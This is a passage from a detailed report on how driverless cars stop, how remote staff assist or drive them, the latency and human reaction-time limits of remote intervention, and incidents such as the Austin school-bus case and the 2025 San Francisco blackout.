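Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding this dilemma by keeping cars off roads where the manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if the cars could otherwise drive there. A motorway with no hard shoulder might be one example. Brettin and colleagues' proposal for remote operation is similar, since it also limits cars to places where they can stop acceptably.

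Kröger and Brettin tested their reasoning in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. For five causes of a stop, the group worked through chains of yes-or-no questions to determine what the car would do. In most cases it could reach a minimal risk condition, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design. The exercise covered privately owned cars and does not show how often each outcome would occur.

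The authors also found that the rules say little about how a car should leave the stopped state:

- The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.
- German and Swiss rules have the remote operator check the manoeuvres that the car proposes and accept a suitable one. In Germany, this operator is the technical supervision, who must also suggest an alternative if the car asks for one.
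- None of these rules explains what to do with a car whose fault persists, or with one that can still drive but has lost, for example, its backup power.

Rules and standards differ on whether a person must be involved before a stopped car resumes its trip. ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction, whereas the EU wording appears to accept the car's own checks.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

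A stopped car can also harm people who are nowhere near it. San Francisco's fire department logged at least 39 robotaxi incidents in less than six months of 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco's fire chief is fed up with robotaxis* (2023). Twice, a car blocked a firehouse driveway, and another firehouse had to send an ambulance to a medical emergency. One stopped car forced a fire engine to back up and take another route to a burning building. Another parked with a tyre on a fire hose.

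*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from news reports and official records, including the car that blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting in March 2026. In another case, in 2024, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as their makers intended, but partly blocked traffic. Other cases are mass stoppages, in which many cars stand still at the same time.

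A collection like this shows how stopping can go wrong, but not how often it does. Some accounts may also be exaggerated. One entry, from a public hearing, describes a car that prevented police from responding to a mass shooting. It may refer to the June 2023 shooting in San Francisco's Mission District, where the Los Angeles Times reported that the car blocked only one lane and another was open. The fire department said the result could have been "catastrophic" on a narrower street.

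Stopping does not help when officers need the car to do something unusual. In August 2025, police responding to a grass fire turned traffic around on Interstate 280 in California, and a Waymo could not follow. A Waymo remote assistant called 911 to ask for officers to drive it away, according to a Verge item, *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. An officer took about 30 minutes to move it, according to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written site that cites TechCrunch.

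NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones in its "clear pattern" letter to developers of driverless cars, dated 8 July 2026. It called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases". Engineers use "functional insufficiency" when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation. Koopman also uses the term for the Cruise crash.

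NHTSA told developers to prioritize the problem, announced meetings by the end of July and said it would keep using its enforcement powers. The letter named no company and, unlike the new laws on emergency scenes, set no detailed requirements. Axios (2026) reported that Waymo was clearly the target and that the company declined to comment. It also reported that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish offenders.

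Waymo had answered earlier complaints by pointing to its work with emergency services. In April, WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reported that Waymo said that responders' feedback had helped improve the service and that the company had trained more than 35,000 responders in person. Waymo has also launched a free online course with GHSA, an American road-safety association.

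Training helps an officer who has to move a car, but it doesn't prevent the car from getting in the way, and it takes up responders' time. In 2023, Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, said that a department with 160,000 calls a year could not look after cars blocking its route. NHTSA likewise put the duty on the technology, which it said must "get out of the way".

The problem has continued since the letter. On 14 September, an empty Waymo held up an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*, a brief item on a minor car site. The evidence is stronger for one of the two incidents behind California's freeway ban. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) cites widely shared video of a Waymo in San Francisco on 6 November, which tried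 to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic when it should have waited behind them.

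## What can remote staff see and do?

Remote staff can look through a driverless car's cameras, respond to its requests for help and suggest where it should go. At most companies they cannot steer or brake it. Tesla is the exception, because its staff can drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven American companies sent US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The others came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey was investigating the companies, so their letters are better evidence of what staff are allowed to do than of how well they do it.

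### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they close. It sends a question to an available Waymo remote assistant who is certified for that type of request, and stays in control of the car while it waits.

The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras, next to a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Comparing the two can show what is causing the confusion. The assistant can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

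Remote staff can answer some questions with just a "yes" or "no", or by choosing a lane. In harder cases, they can draw a suggested path for the car. They also handle requests that have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean.

The software then compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment. In a video that Waymo cited in its letter to Markey, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room and follows a second suggestion to rejoin the road.

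An exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then moves on to a request from another car. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before anyone answers them. If advice doesn't help, a roadside crew may have to collect the car.

Motional and May Mobility rely more on confirmation requests, in which the car proposes a plan and waits for approval. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends its plan to an assistant. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. May Mobility's assistants can lift restrictions that engineers set in advance by approving manoeuvres outside the car's "pre-approved driving behavior".

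### A car that is wrong but confident

Waymo's remote assistants respond only to requests from the software, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not watch the cars continuously, so the software must detect a problem before anyone can help. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, it may never send a request, and staff would have no reason to check on the car.

Waymo's trouble with school buses in autumn 2025 shows how this can happen. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on to make room, because the software wrongly determined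 that they were in its way.

Waymo attributed these decisions to the software alone. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for traffic violations and no collisions.

Remote staff sometimes get involved for reasons other than uncertainty in the software's decisions. Riders can call for help, and a Waymo that detects a collision alerts remote staff automatically. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. This suggests that they watch the state of the fleet more than how each car drives. Closer monitoring by staff ready to step in would count as remote driving under the British definition.

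Koopman thinks that Waymo's public wording hides how much people contribute. Waymo states on its help pages that a car in autonomous mode is responsible for its own driving at all times. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that a car isn't in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend". Under J3016, the car is still in autonomous mode because the software does the driving. His objection still makes sense in everyday language, because most passengers would probably want to know that a person hundreds of miles away had picked their lane.

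### Seven companies compared

The table draws on the companies' letters and on *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff based on those letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Where staff work | Driving licence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Coursework, shadowing and hands-on practice |
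| May Mobility | No | Michigan | US | Multi-day course, simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles |
| Motional | No | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with physical disabilities | About 60 days, including practice on a closed course |
| Nuro | No | United States | US | Qualification programme, without details |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases |
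| Waymo | No, but a US team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months |
| Zoox | No | United States | US | Training to California's requirements, with regular tests |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American traffic rules, and calls the practice an unnecessary risk. Waymo says it trains these assistants in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and police, to its US-based Event Response Team. The senator's concern is reasonable, but he offers no evidence that the Philippine staff give worse answers. The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin school-bus case, described below, was in Michigan.

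Working conditions may matter as much as location. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. At May Mobility, a shift includes just under seven hours of active work, with a ten-minute break every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its assistants partly by how quickly they handle requests, and Motional also measures how long requests take to resolve. Timing requests could encourage staff to guess when a picture is unclear, though a Waymo assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain.

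### Driving a stuck car from a distance

Tesla's remote operators can first try advising the car, changing its path or destination, rebooting its systems, or nudging it a short way forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, they can take direct control, which J3016 would class as remote driving. Tesla told Markey they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, although elsewhere in the same letter it said the car had to be stationary. Once they take over, the software limits them to 10 mph.

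Tesla has reported five crashes during remote driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by Electrek. In July 2025, an operator in Austin was helping a car that wouldn't move forward and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor and no passengers aboard.

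The other three crashes were slower and caused only property damage. In May, an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In August, operators hit a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, both at about 1 mph or less.

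Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the reports only cover crashes. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of takeovers, so outsiders cannot calculate how often remote driving fails. All five crashes happened below the 10 mph cap. The low speed probably kept the damage small, but it couldn't help an operator see a fence or a stump.

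Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A member of the US team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Axios wrote that the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin the following month showed the limits of remote supervision when a car needs urgent intervention. Tesla justifies remote driving by citing this kind of situation, since an operator can move the car without waiting for a responder or field worker. Some low-speed scrapes might be acceptable if the road is cleared sooner. However, Tesla has not shown how often its operators manage to do that, or how long they take.

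### Can staff order a moving car to stop?

Only Motional told Markey that its remote staff may direct a car to stop. They can do so in limited circumstances, such as an unusual road condition or an emergency scene, and the car's own system carries out the stop. Motional added that most remote interactions happen when the car is stationary or moving very slowly, so it is unclear whether the instruction is meant for a car at full speed.

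Tesla's examples to Markey of commands that its operators can send did not include stopping the car. The operators also cannot stop a car travelling at normal speed by taking direct control, because they cannot take over at that speed. Aurora and May Mobility ruled out any remote control of the brakes, and Waymo wrote that remote assistance is not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

The companies may have left some powers out of their letters. Zoox's letter to Markey, for example, did not mention stopping cars, but according to its rider manual, support staff can ask a car to pull over when a passenger calls. But a stop command is useful only if someone knows the car should stop. An assistant who is answering a question from one car cannot see that another car is about to drive past a school bus.

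### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car sent remote staff a question about a school bus, and a staff member answered it incorrectly. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the fullest account.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then overtook the bus.

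The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers broke the same rule at the same stop, which supports Waymo's argument that people often drive badly around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who said that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses and that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin school district. That total is hard to compare with Waymo's record without knowing how many buses each group encountered. In this case, the Waymo had done better than the human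 drivers until the assistant replied.

It is unclear why the assistant said "No". Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The lack of a licence is an unlikely explanation given the assistant's location, because it is Waymo's overseas staff who don't need a US licence. Seeing other cars drive past may also have led the assistant to think the bus had finished loading, but that is speculation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It opened its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so final findings are likely in early 2027.

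The incident came two months after Waymo finished updating its software, and there were others. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations occurred after the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. NHTSA is still investigating the causes, so it is not known how many of the later violations followed a wrong answer from a person.

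### Advice that releases a car

The assistant's mistake sent the Waymo past a bus that was loading children. The opposite mistake, saying that the bus's signals were on when they were off, would have mattered much less, because the car would have waited longer than necessary and perhaps annoyed the drivers behind.

This asymmetry affects how sure an assistant should be before releasing a car. Let p be the probability that the signals are on, C the harm expected from driving past an active bus, and c the cost of waiting for no reason. Driving on is the better choice only if

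p·C < (1 − p)·c, or p < c/(c + C)

If driving past a bus with its signals on is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1%.

One answer from a good assistant may not be enough to meet that standard. Suppose the software assigns a 50% chance to the signals being on, and assistants are right 99% of the time. After a "No", there is still a 1% chance that the signals are on, ten times the limit. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.01%, provided the two don't err for the same reason, such as a blurred picture. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company could sensibly accept "stay" from one person and require more evidence for "go".

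A car that waits for permission in front of an ambulance can do harm, so the decision to wait or move has to take account of where the car is standing. After a collision, though, there is usually a good reason to wait. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant, also in Novi, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In the 2023 Cruise crash, by contrast, the car began to pull over before remote staff could assess the scene.

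The companies say their cars will reject bad advice. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made the more modest claim that its system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths, and said it checks this with every software release. Markey's office believes the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

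The case shows that the software's ability to reject bad advice depends on the type of advice. If a remote assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse the path. But the software sent the question about the bus because it could not settle the matter alone. It had little basis for rejecting the answer, unless engineers had programmed it to treat a "No" as unreliable whenever its own sensors still suggested flashing lights. The Waymo could presumably still have braked for a child in its path, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out too late for anyone to brake.

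### How often staff intervene

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars receive remote help. He had asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person changed the car's driving plan.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests was not a useful measure, because the cars resolve most of them without help. May Mobility said its rate changes constantly and companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy. Tesla left the question out of its reply and referred to trade secrets in general terms, while Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions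 in 2022 to about 6%, but not whether the total number of interactions had risen or fallen.

The objection about comparability has some merit, since a question about a dirty seat should not count the same as one about a school bus. But Markey's second figure would have avoided much of this problem, because it covers only sessions in which a person changed what the car was going to do.

Without such figures, we cannot know whether the wrong answer in Austin was a rare lapse. If Waymo's assistants answered one driving question for every ten of its roughly 500,000 weekly rides and got one answer in 10,000 wrong, they would give about five wrong answers a week. The real number could be far lower or higher.

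Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote staff had played a part. Motional said there had been none. Five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo treated the information as confidential. Tesla did not answer this question either, although two of its cars had by then crashed while remote operators were driving them. According to Electrek, those crashes became public only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA.

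## Can a person intervene in time?

A person already watching a driverless car's video feed needs about two seconds to make it brake, while someone who has just connected may need close to ten. Many collisions develop faster than that, and in those cases only the car's own system can act in time.

In that time the person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and press a button or pedal. For a remote operator, the radio link adds a further delay.

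### From noticing to braking

Suppose a remote operator is watching a car and can brake it. The pictures take 150 milliseconds to arrive, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to respond, and the command takes another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. In those 1.8 seconds, the car travels 25 metres at 50 km/h or 52 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h). Including firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the total stopping distances are 41 and 123 metres.

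The table varies these assumptions. All the delays in it are illustrative.

| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own system, reacting in half a second | 0.5 s | 7 m | 15 m |
| Remote operator already watching, 150 ms each way | 1.8 s | 25 m | 52 m |
| The same operator, 250 ms each way | 2.0 s | 28 m | 58 m |
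| The same operator, 500 ms each way | 2.5 s | 35 m | 73 m |
| Remote operator who first needs 7 s to take in the scene, 150 ms each way | 8.8 s | 122 m | 256 m |

A slow connection costs a few metres in the city, but an operator who starts without knowing the scene costs almost a hundred.

Whether the delay matters depends on how far away the danger is. If a pedestrian steps out at a distance D from a car with speed v and deceleration b, the longest delay that still avoids a collision is

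t = D/v − v/(2b)

A car travelling at 50 km/h must start braking within 1.7 seconds to avoid hitting a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The remote operator in the example brakes a tenth of a second too late, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the operator has only one second to start braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at just over 40 km/h. Software that reacts in half a second stops the car within 23 metres and avoids both collisions.

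### The latencies that companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven American companies for their average and worst-case latencies. The table gives the one-way figures from the companies' letters and from his office's later report.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | Not published |
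| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its transmissions take longer. The slowest transmissions matter most in an emergency and are hard to predict. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites earlier work that highlighted how much the longest delays vary when cars are driven remotely over commercial 5G networks.

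Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo told Markey that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, and that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad. Both have a point. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 55 ms to cross the roughly 11,000 km between San Francisco and Manila. That is over half of the 100 ms difference between the American and overseas centres, and no improvement to the network can remove it. But with an extra 100 ms each way, a car at 50 km/h travels only about 3 metres further before the response arrives.

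Tesla's silence is the most serious gap because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can steer and brake the car remotely. Tesla did say that its system checks connection quality before accepting remote commands, but it did not say what quality it requires.

### Why delay matters more when a person is steering

A remote driver steers by a picture of where the car was a moment ago. If the car drifts left, the driver sees the drift late and the correction arrives later still. By then the car may need a larger correction, or it may already be coming back, in which case the driver's command pushes it too far the other way. With a long enough delay, the car starts to weave. Slowing down helps because the car then moves less between the picture and the command.

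Markey's office cites *Teleoperation* (Neumeier and colleagues, 2019) for the claim that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. The researchers had 28 people drive through several situations in a simulator with different delays. Participants' driving was already worse at about 300 ms. Delays that varied during the drive did not consistently make it worse, which is mildly reassuring for remote driving over mobile networks, where delays vary.

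A person steering a car remotely experiences the delay in both directions, but Markey's office compares this threshold with the companies' one-way figures. A link with a delay of 150 ms each way has a total delay of 300 ms, and Motional's would have 380 ms if its staff drove the cars.

More recent experiments have found a similar range. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a small mobile robot under six levels of delay. They drove more slowly as the delay grew, with the first statistically significant drop in speed between 200 and 300 ms. The paper attributes this to people deliberately giving up speed for precision. At delays beyond that range, they became less able to compensate. The sample was small (the reported statistics imply ten participants), and a robot in a laboratory can slow down without holding up traffic.

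*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) used a steering wheel, pedals and a real wireless network, though the vehicle did not reproduce the dynamics of a full-size car. Commands took about 100 ms to reach the vehicle, and information took 300 ms to come back. The researchers also tested command delays of 300 to 500 ms. They added human drivers because the simple control program that acted as the operator in their earlier simulations could not anticipate or adapt as people do, or reproduce their reaction delays. Estimates of safe latency based on such a program may therefore be too strict or too lenient.

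None of these three experiments used a full-size car in traffic, so 300 ms is better treated as a warning level than a safety limit.

Latency matters much less when a remote assistant advises a stationary car, because the car isn't moving towards anything while it waits and its own system still does the driving when it sets off. Waymo and Zoox both made this argument to Markey, and it is largely right. Waymo said that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant spends looking at the scene. In five seconds a cyclist riding at 20 km/h travels 28 metres, compared with less than 2 metres during 300 ms of network delay. Most of the risk of outdated advice therefore comes from the time people take to think, so the car has to check the scene again before it acts.

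A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation for the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The bus had its stop arms out before the car sent its question and still had them out when the car drove past, so a picture that was a second old would also have shown them out.

Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum latency for remote assistance. A single limit might not be very useful, since the same delay matters more when the car is still moving than when it is parked at the kerb.

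### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Tesla's five known crashes under remote driving suggest that delay is only part of the problem. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, still counted five such crashes in November, among the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025.

The two crashes in August 2026 happened in tight spaces. In Dallas, the car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and in Austin the operator was steering through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, according to UA.News. At 1 mph, a car moves 13 centimetres during a total delay of 300 ms. That could matter in a narrow gap, but the operators are at least as likely to have misjudged where the car's corners were. Electrek points out that remote drivers have a limited view of the surroundings and cannot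 feel the vehicle move.

The operator in the January 2026 crash in Austin also should have had enough time to react. According to Tesla's filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the operator took over when the car was stationary, drove straight on and scraped the front left fender and tyre against a construction barricade at about 9 mph. The weather was clear, the barricade was not moving, and the operator controlled the speed. Tesla did not explain in the filing why the operator didn't stop in time.

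The safety monitor in the car suffered minor injuries when a remote operator drove it into the fence in July 2025, according to celebsover50.pages.dev's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, apparently a repost of a news article. The monitors in both of the faster crashes had asked for remote help, but neither prevented the collision. At 8 mph, a car travels more than 5 metres before a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react can respond.

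Motorhead contrasts Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, which have more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, none with a remote driver in control. Neither company lets its remote staff drive, so such a crash could hardly have happened, and the record isn't evidence that their staff are better. A car that stays stuck while it waits for a roadside crew creates other risks that crash reports don't capture.

The reports also make these crashes hard to count. Motorhead found that Tesla listed its automated driving system as engaged in all five cases and did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field in two of them. Anyone relying only on those fields would miss some of the crashes in which a person was driving.

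### Watching a system that rarely fails

Having somebody watch each car continuously would save time, since that person would already know the scene when something went wrong, but people are bad at watching for events that almost never happen. A monitor who looks away for a few seconds usually finds that nothing has changed, and gradually learns that looking away is harmless. Monitors also have no steering or braking to keep their attention on the road. Improving the system makes the problem worse, because the monitor then has even less reason to expect a failure.

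Motorhead reports that Tesla's cars crashed 24 times in nearly 2 million miles of fully driverless operation through September 2026, or about once every 80,000 miles. If the cars averaged 20 mph, a person who watched one car full-time would see a crash about once every two years. Near misses would be more frequent, but on most shifts the person would still have nothing to do.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this loss of attention in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to report its rare double steps. After the first half-hour, the share of double steps they detected fell by about ten percentage points. Traffic is more interesting than a blank dial, so attention may fade at a different rate, but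 a supervisor of driverless cars would be watching for events far rarer than the double steps.

Companies try to keep remote staff alert. Tesla told Markey that its software detects inattention, and Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. These measures can stop someone from looking at a phone, but they are less effective when a person is looking at the right screen and thinking about something else.

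### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-known failure of a human monitor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car struck and killed her. A person was behind the wheel to supervise the car, so the crash is evidence about supervision, not about driverless service.

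The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2–1.5 s | Its classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it loses her earlier track, so it does not correctly predict that she will cross the car's path. |
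| 1.2 s | The system recognises an imminent collision. A one-second suppression of braking begins. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gradually. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The car was still moving at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The operator braked less than a second afterwards.

Uber had added the one-second suppression to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with any real danger during that second, but the system gave no warning until the second was over, when no human could have reacted in time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

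The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. An operator who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 6 metres per second squared would have needed about 62 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in just over three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

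The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator was at fault, but Uber had relied mainly on one person's attention for safety in a job where attention tends to fail.

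### Joining a scene cold

Remote assistants who respond only to requests do not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but they join a scene without having seen what led up to it. They may have to work out which vehicles are moving, whether a pedestrian is waiting or about to cross, and what the car was trying to do.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes on a monitor for between 1 and 20 seconds. Each person then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated their speeds relative to the viewer's own car. Placement improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The study was about drivers who have to take back control of an automated car, but remote staff are in much the same position as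 its participants because they also look at an unfamiliar road on a screen.

People can react sooner than this, but possibly without understanding the scene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take over from automation. The drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, and averages under different conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Remote staff would probably be slower, because these drivers sat behind the wheel, supervising or standing by, and had no network delay. A quick response can also be wrong, such as swerving into a lane the driver has not checked.

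Waymo's replay of earlier video gives an assistant some of the missing context, but watching it also takes time. That delay is acceptable when a car has stopped at roadworks, but it makes the replay useless when a car is about to hit something.

### Which dangers leave enough time?

When a child runs out between parked cars or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, there may be less than two seconds to react, so only the car can respond. Waymo and Zoox told Senator Markey that their cars do not depend on remote staff to avoid collisions in real time.

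In the 2023 Cruise crash, no remote operator could have braked in time to prevent the first impact. But someone who was already watching and had the power to stop the car might have cut short the seven seconds or so of danger that followed its first stop. Koopman's remedy, making the car wait for permission before it moved again, would not have depended on anyone's reaction time.

A person has a better chance of intervening in time when a danger develops slowly and they can see it coming. Tesla's safety monitor in Austin had time to stop a slow-moving taxi before it reached a reversing delivery truck. A remote operator who can stop a car might likewise keep it out of a flooded street or a closed construction zone, but only if someone is watching or the car signals for help.

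Remote staff are most useful when the car has already stopped and they have to decide whether it should move. They then have time to look again, ask a colleague or call the police, and a few hundred milliseconds of latency make little difference.

Lower speeds give people more time to intervene. At 10 mph (16 km/h), Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car with a 1.8-second delay and firm braking stops in about 10 metres, compared with 41 metres at 50 km/h. The shorter stopping distance makes remote braking practical on an open street, but it did not protect the parked SUV in Dallas, which was beside the car when the operator took over.

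## What happens when many cars need help at once?

Remote staff usually have time to think about a stopped car if few other cars are waiting. When hundreds of cars request help at once, the requests form a queue, and each car waits in the street where it stopped. A surge of requests added to traffic jams in San Francisco in December 2025. Three months later, at least 100 cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, possibly because they had lost contact with the company's computers.

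### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a confirmation request first and waits for their answer.

Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account of the cars' behaviour in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless passenger services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars coped well for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting for answers at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

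Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In the affected area, its cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

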